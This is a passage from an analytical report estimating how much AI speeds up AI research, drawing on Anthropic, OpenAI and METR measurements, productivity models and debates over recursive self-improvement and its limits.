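The same index value can therefore go with a large or a small speedup. In the first row, if the AL4 work had stayed at AL3, the speedup would still have been 1.82 times. Moving that work from "collaborates" to "leads" would then have raised the share that AI leads from zero to 26% but made people only 23% faster.

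In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. These figures measure how much AI the company runs and could greatly overstate the useful output.

Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations to monitor measures like this one, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In a separate assessment, METR gave more weight to benchmark scores and internal data than to staff polls. It discounted the polls because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how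 much."

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks and complete those that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also said it was making strong progress towards its next goal, an AI researcher by March 2028.

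*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks of this length without help. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition of an intern includes human direction.

How much time such agents save depends on how often they fail and how much help they need. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take six hours by hand, and spends half an hour per task describing it and checking the result. The agents succeed on six tasks, four of them after an hour of help each, and the researcher does the other four by hand. The work takes 33 hours instead of 60, a speedup of 1.8 times. If helping takes three hours per task, the speedup falls to about 1.5 times. If the agents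 instead succeed on nine tasks, five of them after an hour of help each, it rises to 3.75 times. In all three cases, more than half of the successful tasks needed the researcher's help.

The technology writer Ramez Naam was less impressed by OpenAI's evidence. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read the company's chart of real research tasks as flat while scores on many benchmarks were rising quickly. If the tasks stayed equally hard, a flat line is good evidence that the benchmark gains hadn't carried over to OpenAI's own research, but if researchers gave newer models harder tasks, the models could have improved without the line rising. Real tasks are more relevant than benchmarks for estimating a speedup, but a benchmark gives every model the same problems.

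### Optimizing code and choosing the next step

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. As it explained in June, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing any of the original tests of correctness. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

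Successive speedups multiply, so this doesn't make Claude 13 times as productive as the researcher. Two fourfold improvements make the code 16 times as fast, and a third makes it 64 times as fast. A 52-fold speedup is therefore equivalent to a little under three fourfold improvements. If each took a person four to eight hours, the whole job would take about 11 to 23 hours. It would probably take much longer in practice, because people tend to find the easy improvements first, and many might never reach 52-fold.

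Anthropic reported how much faster the code became but not how long Claude worked on it, so the test shows a better result but doesn't measure time saved. The company also warned against reading the 52x figure as a speedup for real training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains Anthropic's main models.

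Even a real speedup of this size might not make a researcher much faster. If each experiment takes an hour to run and another hour to plan and interpret, making the run 52 times as fast reduces the total from two hours to about 61 minutes, so the researcher can do roughly twice as many experiments.

The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started with the same code. The rise from three to 52 in eleven months is a very large improvement in one kind of research work, where the goal is fixed and each attempt gets a clear score. In METR's pilot with a fine-tuning script, people were only 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one. The models and tasks were different, but the pilot suggests that the multiple by which code improves can be far larger than the multiple by which people save time.

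Anthropic's other test concerns judgment. It used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which the company's researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models read only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

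Mythos Preview's suggestion won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025. With 129 moments, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from about 56% to 72%, so its success against the researchers is unlikely to be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the improvement over Opus 4.5 is about two standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of progress.

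Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgment than the company's staff. A second researcher of equal skill would probably also have beaten the first one at many of those moments. Anthropic says that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. A panel of researchers who saw the same material would have provided one.

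Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, which makes it unlikely that the judge simply preferred Claude's answers. For a rough estimate of Claude's overall advantage, suppose a fraction *w* of researchers' decisions resemble the detours and the rest resemble the strong moves. Claude's suggestion is then better with probability 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*), which exceeds one half only if *w* is above about 68%. Good researchers presumably take wrong turns less often than that, although the strong moves may have been unusually strong.

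The judge knew that the researcher's detour had gone badly and that the strong moves had worked, but nobody had tried the model's suggestions. If knowing these outcomes influenced the judge, the 64% is too high and the 20% too low. The test also doesn't measure how people perform when working with a model. A researcher who can recognize a good suggestion might benefit from a model that is right one time in five, if reading the bad suggestions takes little time.

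### Research with and without a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published what it called the first demonstration of Claude carrying out an open-ended research project from start to finish. The question was roughly whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude-powered agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97%.

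The agents' result is impressive, but they had more resources than the people. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, while the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used computing power that cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. The comparison doesn't show how far the people would have got with ten times as long, but it suggests a large saving in human time, since the agents designed all the experiments and people contributed little beyond the choice of problem and the scoring rubric.

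The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. The method may have suited the particular setup, which also happens when people try many ideas against one score. The 97% therefore overstates the value of the work for someone who needs a method that works on large models.

Agents have done worse when researchers judged the finished work instead of relying on a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

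Using unpublished work made it unlikely that the models had read the answers during training. The original authors knew the questions better than almost anyone else, but they may have been strict judges of an approach that differed from their own. Two cases also can't establish how often agents fail. If agents produced acceptable research half of the time, they would still fail both times in one out of four such studies.

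Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do research alone, not how much they help a researcher. Suppose a project takes twelve weeks, six of them engineering, and an agent can do all the engineering while a person makes the research decisions. The person could finish in a little over six weeks, nearly twice as fast, even if the agent would have produced a worthless paper alone. But if the agent chose the experiments instead and chose the wrong ones, much of its engineering would be wasted, and the person might save no time.

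The presence of a score is a plausible reason for the different outcomes of Anthropic's demonstration and this study, though it may not be the main one, because they also used different models and problems. An agent with a score can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works. Without one, it also has to decide what counts as a good answer, and Anthropic says Claude is still far behind people in judgment about goals. The gains on tasks with a clear score are therefore likely to overstate the gains in research as a whole.

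### Randomized trials of research work

No published randomized trial appears to have compared machine-learning researchers working with AI to similar researchers working without it. METR's fine-tuning pilot randomized which model people used, but everyone had AI. METR's 2025 trial, which contradicted developers' beliefs about how much AI sped them up, included developers of machine-learning libraries, but it measured software maintenance. Claims about how much AI speeds up AI research therefore have not been tested in a comparable experiment.

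*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of laboratory work in which 153 novices used either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together model a virology workflow. AI did not significantly increase the share of participants who completed the whole workflow, which was the trial's main measure. The share was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without.

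These percentages correspond to only four people with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, which would have nearly doubled the completion rate.

Success on the individual tasks is more informative because more people completed them. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but no benefit or some harm would also fit the data.

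The trial is only indirect evidence about AI laboratories. Its participants were beginners, and much of their work was physical, so a model could provide instructions but couldn't do the work for them. In machine learning, an agent can run the experiment itself. The models also date from mid-2025. But in AI laboratories too, a model's high scores on questions about a field don't guarantee that people who use it will get much more done. Many models already scored well on biology benchmarks when the trial began.

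For a few months, another study seemed to provide much stronger evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the introduction of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in a large company's materials laboratory. It claimed that teams received the tool in random order, and that scientists with access discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product prototypes. The paper attracted wide attention because it seemed to trace AI's effect from discovery to new products.

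In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the paper's data, or in the research itself. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive where it had appeared and from the journal that was considering it. Estimates of how much AI speeds up science should therefore not use the paper's figures, either directly or through earlier articles that cite it. MIT's decision isn't evidence that the true effect is small.

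## What the gap implies for automating AI research

Estimating how much a coding speedup accelerates AI progress takes two more steps, because researchers do more than write code and their experiments need computing power. The first is to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total effective output, in coding and other work. The second is to estimate R&D speedup, the factor by which AI raises the pace of a laboratory's AI progress.

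Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated both in a July 2026 note, starting from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. The note gives his own view, which some of his colleagues dispute. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa divides research into code and everything else, and combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input:

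output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

*β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With this formula, people who divide their time sensibly keep spending the same share of it on coding however fast coding becomes. The amount of other work then stays the same, and if code output rises by a factor *M*:

researcher uplift = *M*^*β*

With eight times the code and half of the time spent on coding, this gives 8^0.5, or 2.83.

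The 50% share of time spent coding is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and he is very unsure of it. The uplift would be 1.87 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding and 4.29 if they spent 70%. An average developer spends 15% of the day writing new code, which would give an uplift of only 1.37, though Kwa's share presumably also covers testing and debugging.

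He also assumes that a line of code is worth as much today as it was before AI, that people divide their time so as to get the most research done, and that AI helps only with code. The last assumption makes the estimate too low. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The other two assumptions probably make the estimate too high.

### Why substitution hardly affects the estimate

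A researcher with plenty of code may still be short of good ideas, so extra code might be a poor replacement for other work. Kwa tested this with a more general formula, in which *σ* measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where *σ* is 1. If *g* is the speedup per hour of coding and *U* is researcher uplift, then:

*U* = [*βg*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

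*M* = *g*^*σ* ÷ *U*^(*σ* − 1)

Anthropic published *M* but not *g*, so Kwa calculated what *g* would have to be to produce eight times as much code:

| *σ* | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, code is a poor replacement for other work, so once coding becomes fast, researchers spend only 17% of their time on it instead of 50%. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must write 23 times as much per hour. The extra time for other work makes up for most of the loss from additional code being less useful. In the last row, code replaces other work so well that researchers spend almost all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold output.

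The estimate is so stable partly by coincidence. When *σ* is near 1, its effect on uplift disappears if *M* is about 7.4 (*e*²), which is close to 8.

The same reasoning rules out some values of *σ*. If *σ* were 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast, and Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible. But this argument assumes that people divide their time well. If they write more code than is useful, *σ* could be lower than their behaviour suggests.

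The value of *σ* hardly affects estimates of today's uplift, but it strongly affects forecasts. Suppose coding became instantaneous and AI still didn't help with anything else. Researcher uplift could never exceed 4 if *σ* were 0.5, because the remaining work would limit it, but it would have no limit if *σ* were 1. Two people who agree about today's uplift could therefore expect very different gains from further progress in coding.

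### Wordier and less useful code

The estimate depends most on whether eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and when Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. In one version, researchers had spent 70% of their coding time on low-stakes code. With AI, they wrote that code 13.8 times as fast and the rest only 2.4 times as fast, for an overall uplift of 2.39.

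AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa found that, among the ten developers in METR's first trial who completed tasks both with and without AI, pull requests with AI allowed added 1.83 times as many lines as those without, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, or about 2.

Kwa called the 1.83 figure sketchy, and the trial used models from early 2025. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than half of the increase in output per person. By his account, AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. It later rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times, although newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones.

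Some of the code may work as intended but contribute little to research. People at METR have used AI to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa thinks such code could bring researcher uplift below 2 if there is a lot of it and each line is worth only 5% to 20% as much as an ordinary one.

His colleague Nate Rush gave these problems more weight. He suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that about half the code might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. With that figure, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of only 1.58. Rush found it plausible that a single researcher could be twice as productive, but thought Kwa had relied too heavily on one measure.

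Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. Rush's objection seems strong, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how far the line count overstates productivity.

### From researcher uplift to R&D speedup

Making researchers twice as productive doesn't make a laboratory twice as fast if they have to share the same number of chips. For the last step, Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

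R&D speedup = researcher uplift^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45

The second factor is 1 when the aim is to isolate AI's contribution from that of extra chips. An uplift of 2.83 then becomes an R&D speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times the code, 50% of time on coding | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| The same, with 30% of time on coding | 1.87 | 1.41 |
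| The same, with 70% of time on coding | 4.29 | 2.23 |
| Kwa's discount for wordier code | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.40 to 1.50 |
| Rush's 2.5 times as much real code | 1.58 | 1.29 |

The exponent is also a judgment that nobody has tested directly, and other estimates imply that researchers' speed matters less. Under Kwa's formula, a laboratory needs an uplift of about 3.5 to double its pace. Redwood Research's post on the fourfold claim put the required uplift at around 5, and said that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implied around 8. The definitions may differ slightly, because the post refers to overall AI progress, some of which comes from larger training runs that faster researchers wouldn't speed up.

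Kwa thinks a low exponent shouldn't be very reassuring, because computing power is growing too. He says it triples every year, which multiplies research input by about 1.6. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research input would be about five times as high, with AI's help accounting for only a factor of two. Progress would rise less than this if new improvements became harder to find.

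### What the gap changes

In the second METR trial, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, which means they coded 1.22 times as fast. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, the overall uplift is 1.10. Anthropic's research staff reported producing four times as much in total, so their figure already covers their other work and goes directly into the last step. The table shows what each figure implies under the three views of how large an uplift would double the pace, assuming that pace follows a power law in uplift.

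| Starting figure | Doubling takes 3.5 | Doubling takes 5 | Doubling takes 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% less time on coding | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Reported fourfold output | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Reported twelvefold output | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

An R&D speedup of 1.06 would leave AI research taking about as long as it does without AI, while a speedup of 2.1 would let a laboratory do two years' work in one. The gap can't be used to measure how much Anthropic's staff exaggerate, because the two figures come from different people, tools and dates, and the trial probably left out the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

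Correcting only for a known error changes the estimate much less. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true uplift would be 2.7, and the R&D speedup would be 1.7 instead of 2.1. The company would then not have doubled its pace, but the acceleration would still be large.

### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

Anthropic has had to assess how much AI speeds up its progress because one of its risk thresholds is a sustained doubling of that progress due to AI. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company said it was well short of such a doubling and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. That assessment is compatible with the fourfold gain that staff reported if they overestimated the gain, or if a laboratory's pace depends only weakly on how productive its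 researchers are. According to Kwa, Anthropic hadn't published its method, so outsiders couldn't tell which explanation it relied on.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

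Later estimates were higher. According to thezvi, the Claude Opus 5.5 system card put the speedup at at least 1.5 times, which doesn't rule out a doubling. The Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7 times.

METR's November assessment measured the pace with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express reported that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, was about 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

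Whether this crosses the threshold depends on the baseline. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. But AI was already helping during the earlier period, and if it had made that work 10% faster, the pace would now be about 1.9 times what it would be without AI. At the upper end of METR's interval, AI would have much more than doubled the pace. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

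The assessment also provides a rough check on staff estimates. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain in August 2025 and a twelvefold gain by October 2026, so their reported uplift grew eightfold. With Greenblatt's exponent, that increase should have made progress 3.1 times as fast, which is above METR's interval. If it takes an uplift of 8 to double the pace, progress should have been twice as fast, which is close to what METR found. The modest acceleration could therefore mean that staff greatly exaggerate their gains, or that they are right and faster researchers don't help the laboratory very much.

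The scores also have weaknesses. They may exaggerate progress because they cover tasks with answers that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to KSL, METR also said Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration at the time.

Outsiders can judge only part of this because of Anthropic's redactions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands on its thresholds.

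### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Even a true doubling might be a single step up, after which progress continues at the new pace. It would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to produce the next one sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration when it would happen without any growth in computing power or staff. In their model, it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

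- the return to research, meaning how much extra research effort improves the efficiency of algorithms
- the increase in research effort from a more capable model
- the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms

They estimate the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They use about 6.5 for the third, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with computing power. The second would then have to be at least 0.15, which means each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

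At the threshold, a model that is one point better adds 15% to research effort. This makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is worth roughly one more point. If a point adds less than 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before, and the acceleration dies out.

To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold from the older model to the newer one, the gain was about 9% per point, or 60% of the gain required for the loop. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true gain per point would be lower.

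The gap between reported and measured speedups has its largest effect here. Suppose that true uplift is 2, the highest median for value in METR's survey, and that it counts for only 0.55 of research effort, as in Greenblatt's formula. Each point then adds about 2.4%, and the loop would have to be more than six times as strong to sustain itself. Naam similarly concluded in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong. People who accept the same model can therefore disagree about whether AI is close to the threshold or far below it, largely because they trust different productivity figures.

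An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six, the gain per point would be 4% at first and 18% later, and the later rate would be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, though the share may have started very small.

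In a note about the paper (METR, 2026), two of its authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed many reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### The case for limits

One of those reasons is that AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model has two equally expensive parts, and AI cuts the cost of one to a tenth. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Cutting the cost of that same part to a tenth again would improve efficiency by only about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress looks explosive until the part that AI can't improve makes up most of the cost.

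Acceleration could also be real but narrow. Algorithms that make models better at code and mathematics might not make them better at tasks that have no clear answers. An index built from benchmarks would then show rapid progress while AI's usefulness elsewhere grew much more slowly.

Naam accepts that AI already helps researchers, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that research has diminishing returns, so each new improvement takes more effort than the last, and doing more research also takes more chips and money. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly argue that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the one before. Both arguments would hold even if every survey respondent were right about their own productivity.

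Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's November figures weaken that point, at least for Anthropic, though much of the evidence comes from models that weren't public in September. Naam himself warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction in the research process will keep AI progress closer to linear than exponential, even as models become central to their own development. As a laboratory adds more agents and computing power to a problem, more of the work is lost or repeated. The post still expects this progress to disrupt society within a few years.

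*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes advances in AI methods from useful applications and from their adoption, which depends on how fast people and organizations can change. In their view, AI could therefore transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The review queues and unused apps in the field studies fit this account. The account applies less clearly to AI laboratories, which build the tools, employ people who want to use them and can change how they work within weeks. A laboratory could speed up its research long before most companies had adapted to the previous year's models.

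### The case for compounding gains

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the opposing argument. It says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, while ideas as important as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. It argues that Claude is good at the routine work, so even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, people can delegate the rest to it and each direct far more work than before.

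This is a strong argument against the idea that AI must match the best researchers before it can speed up progress much. But it concerns people's time, not computing power. If setting directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does everything else without human help, each researcher could direct 20 times as much work. With the same computing power, though, Greenblatt's formula gives an R&D speedup of 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that, in general, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace.

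The company considers it likely that AI development will become substantially automated while people continue to set directions and judge results. It gives two alternatives, a stall and AI that builds its successors alone. It thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve. This trend is reasonable evidence about the next year or two, but it provides little evidence about abilities nobody can measure well, such as choosing which problems matter.

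The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, goes further and expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics. Within a few years, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems, partly by persistently trying many ideas. The comparison seems fair for work that a program can score. But an experiment on a large model takes chips and days to run, so an agent can't try nearly as many ideas as it can in mathematics.

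Coding uplift is useful in forecasting models such as the AI Futures Project's because AI speeds up coding before the rest of AI research. Measuring it therefore gives earlier warning than measuring overall progress. If a model requires an eightfold coding uplift to double the pace of research, even a large error in today's uplift changes the estimate of the current pace only slightly. The error can change the forecast more if the modellers use today's uplift to judge how much of the path to automation is complete.

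In formal forecasts made before the recent acceleration, experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong records) gave a rapid takeoff modest odds. In an August 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave an 8% chance.

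### A wrong level doesn't make the trend slow

METR's first trial found that people overestimated AI's effect at one point in time. It doesn't show that AI's help with research is growing slowly, because showing that would require measuring the true effect at more than one time.

If people always exaggerate by the same factor, their reports still show the correct growth rate. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March 2026 and a twelvefold gain in October. If they overstated the gain threefold both times, the true gain was 1.33-fold in March and fourfold in October, so it still tripled in seven months. The exaggeration would mean only that they reached a fourfold gain seven months later than they thought, which is a short delay for a forecast of when AI research will be automated.

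But the error may not be constant. If staff overstated their gain by a factor of 1.5 in March and by 4 in October, their true uplift rose only from 2.7 to 3. This could happen if people spend more of their time on Cadillac tasks, which they would never have done by hand. As AI improves, there are more such tasks, and people have fewer recent memories of working without it.

The error could also shrink as people gain experience or read about trials like METR's. The two Anthropic polls can't settle this, partly because they used different methods and probably reached different people. The Indian Express reports that a few months before October, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had claimed a gain about half as large. That fits a steady rise, but the comparison has the same weakness.

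METR's trials and survey allow a rough comparison of measured and reported growth. With AI, its returning developers went from 0.84 times their unaided speed to 1.22 times, a 1.45-fold improvement. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts that improvement between 1.05-fold and 2-fold. In METR's survey, the median respondent recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and reported 2 times for March 2026, a 1.54-fold improvement. The two growth figures are close even though the levels are far apart, as expected if the bias in self-reports were constant. This is weak evidence, because the groups, dates and quantities differ and the second trial probably missed some of AI's benefit.

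People who distrusted self-reports didn't make accurate forecasts either. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.
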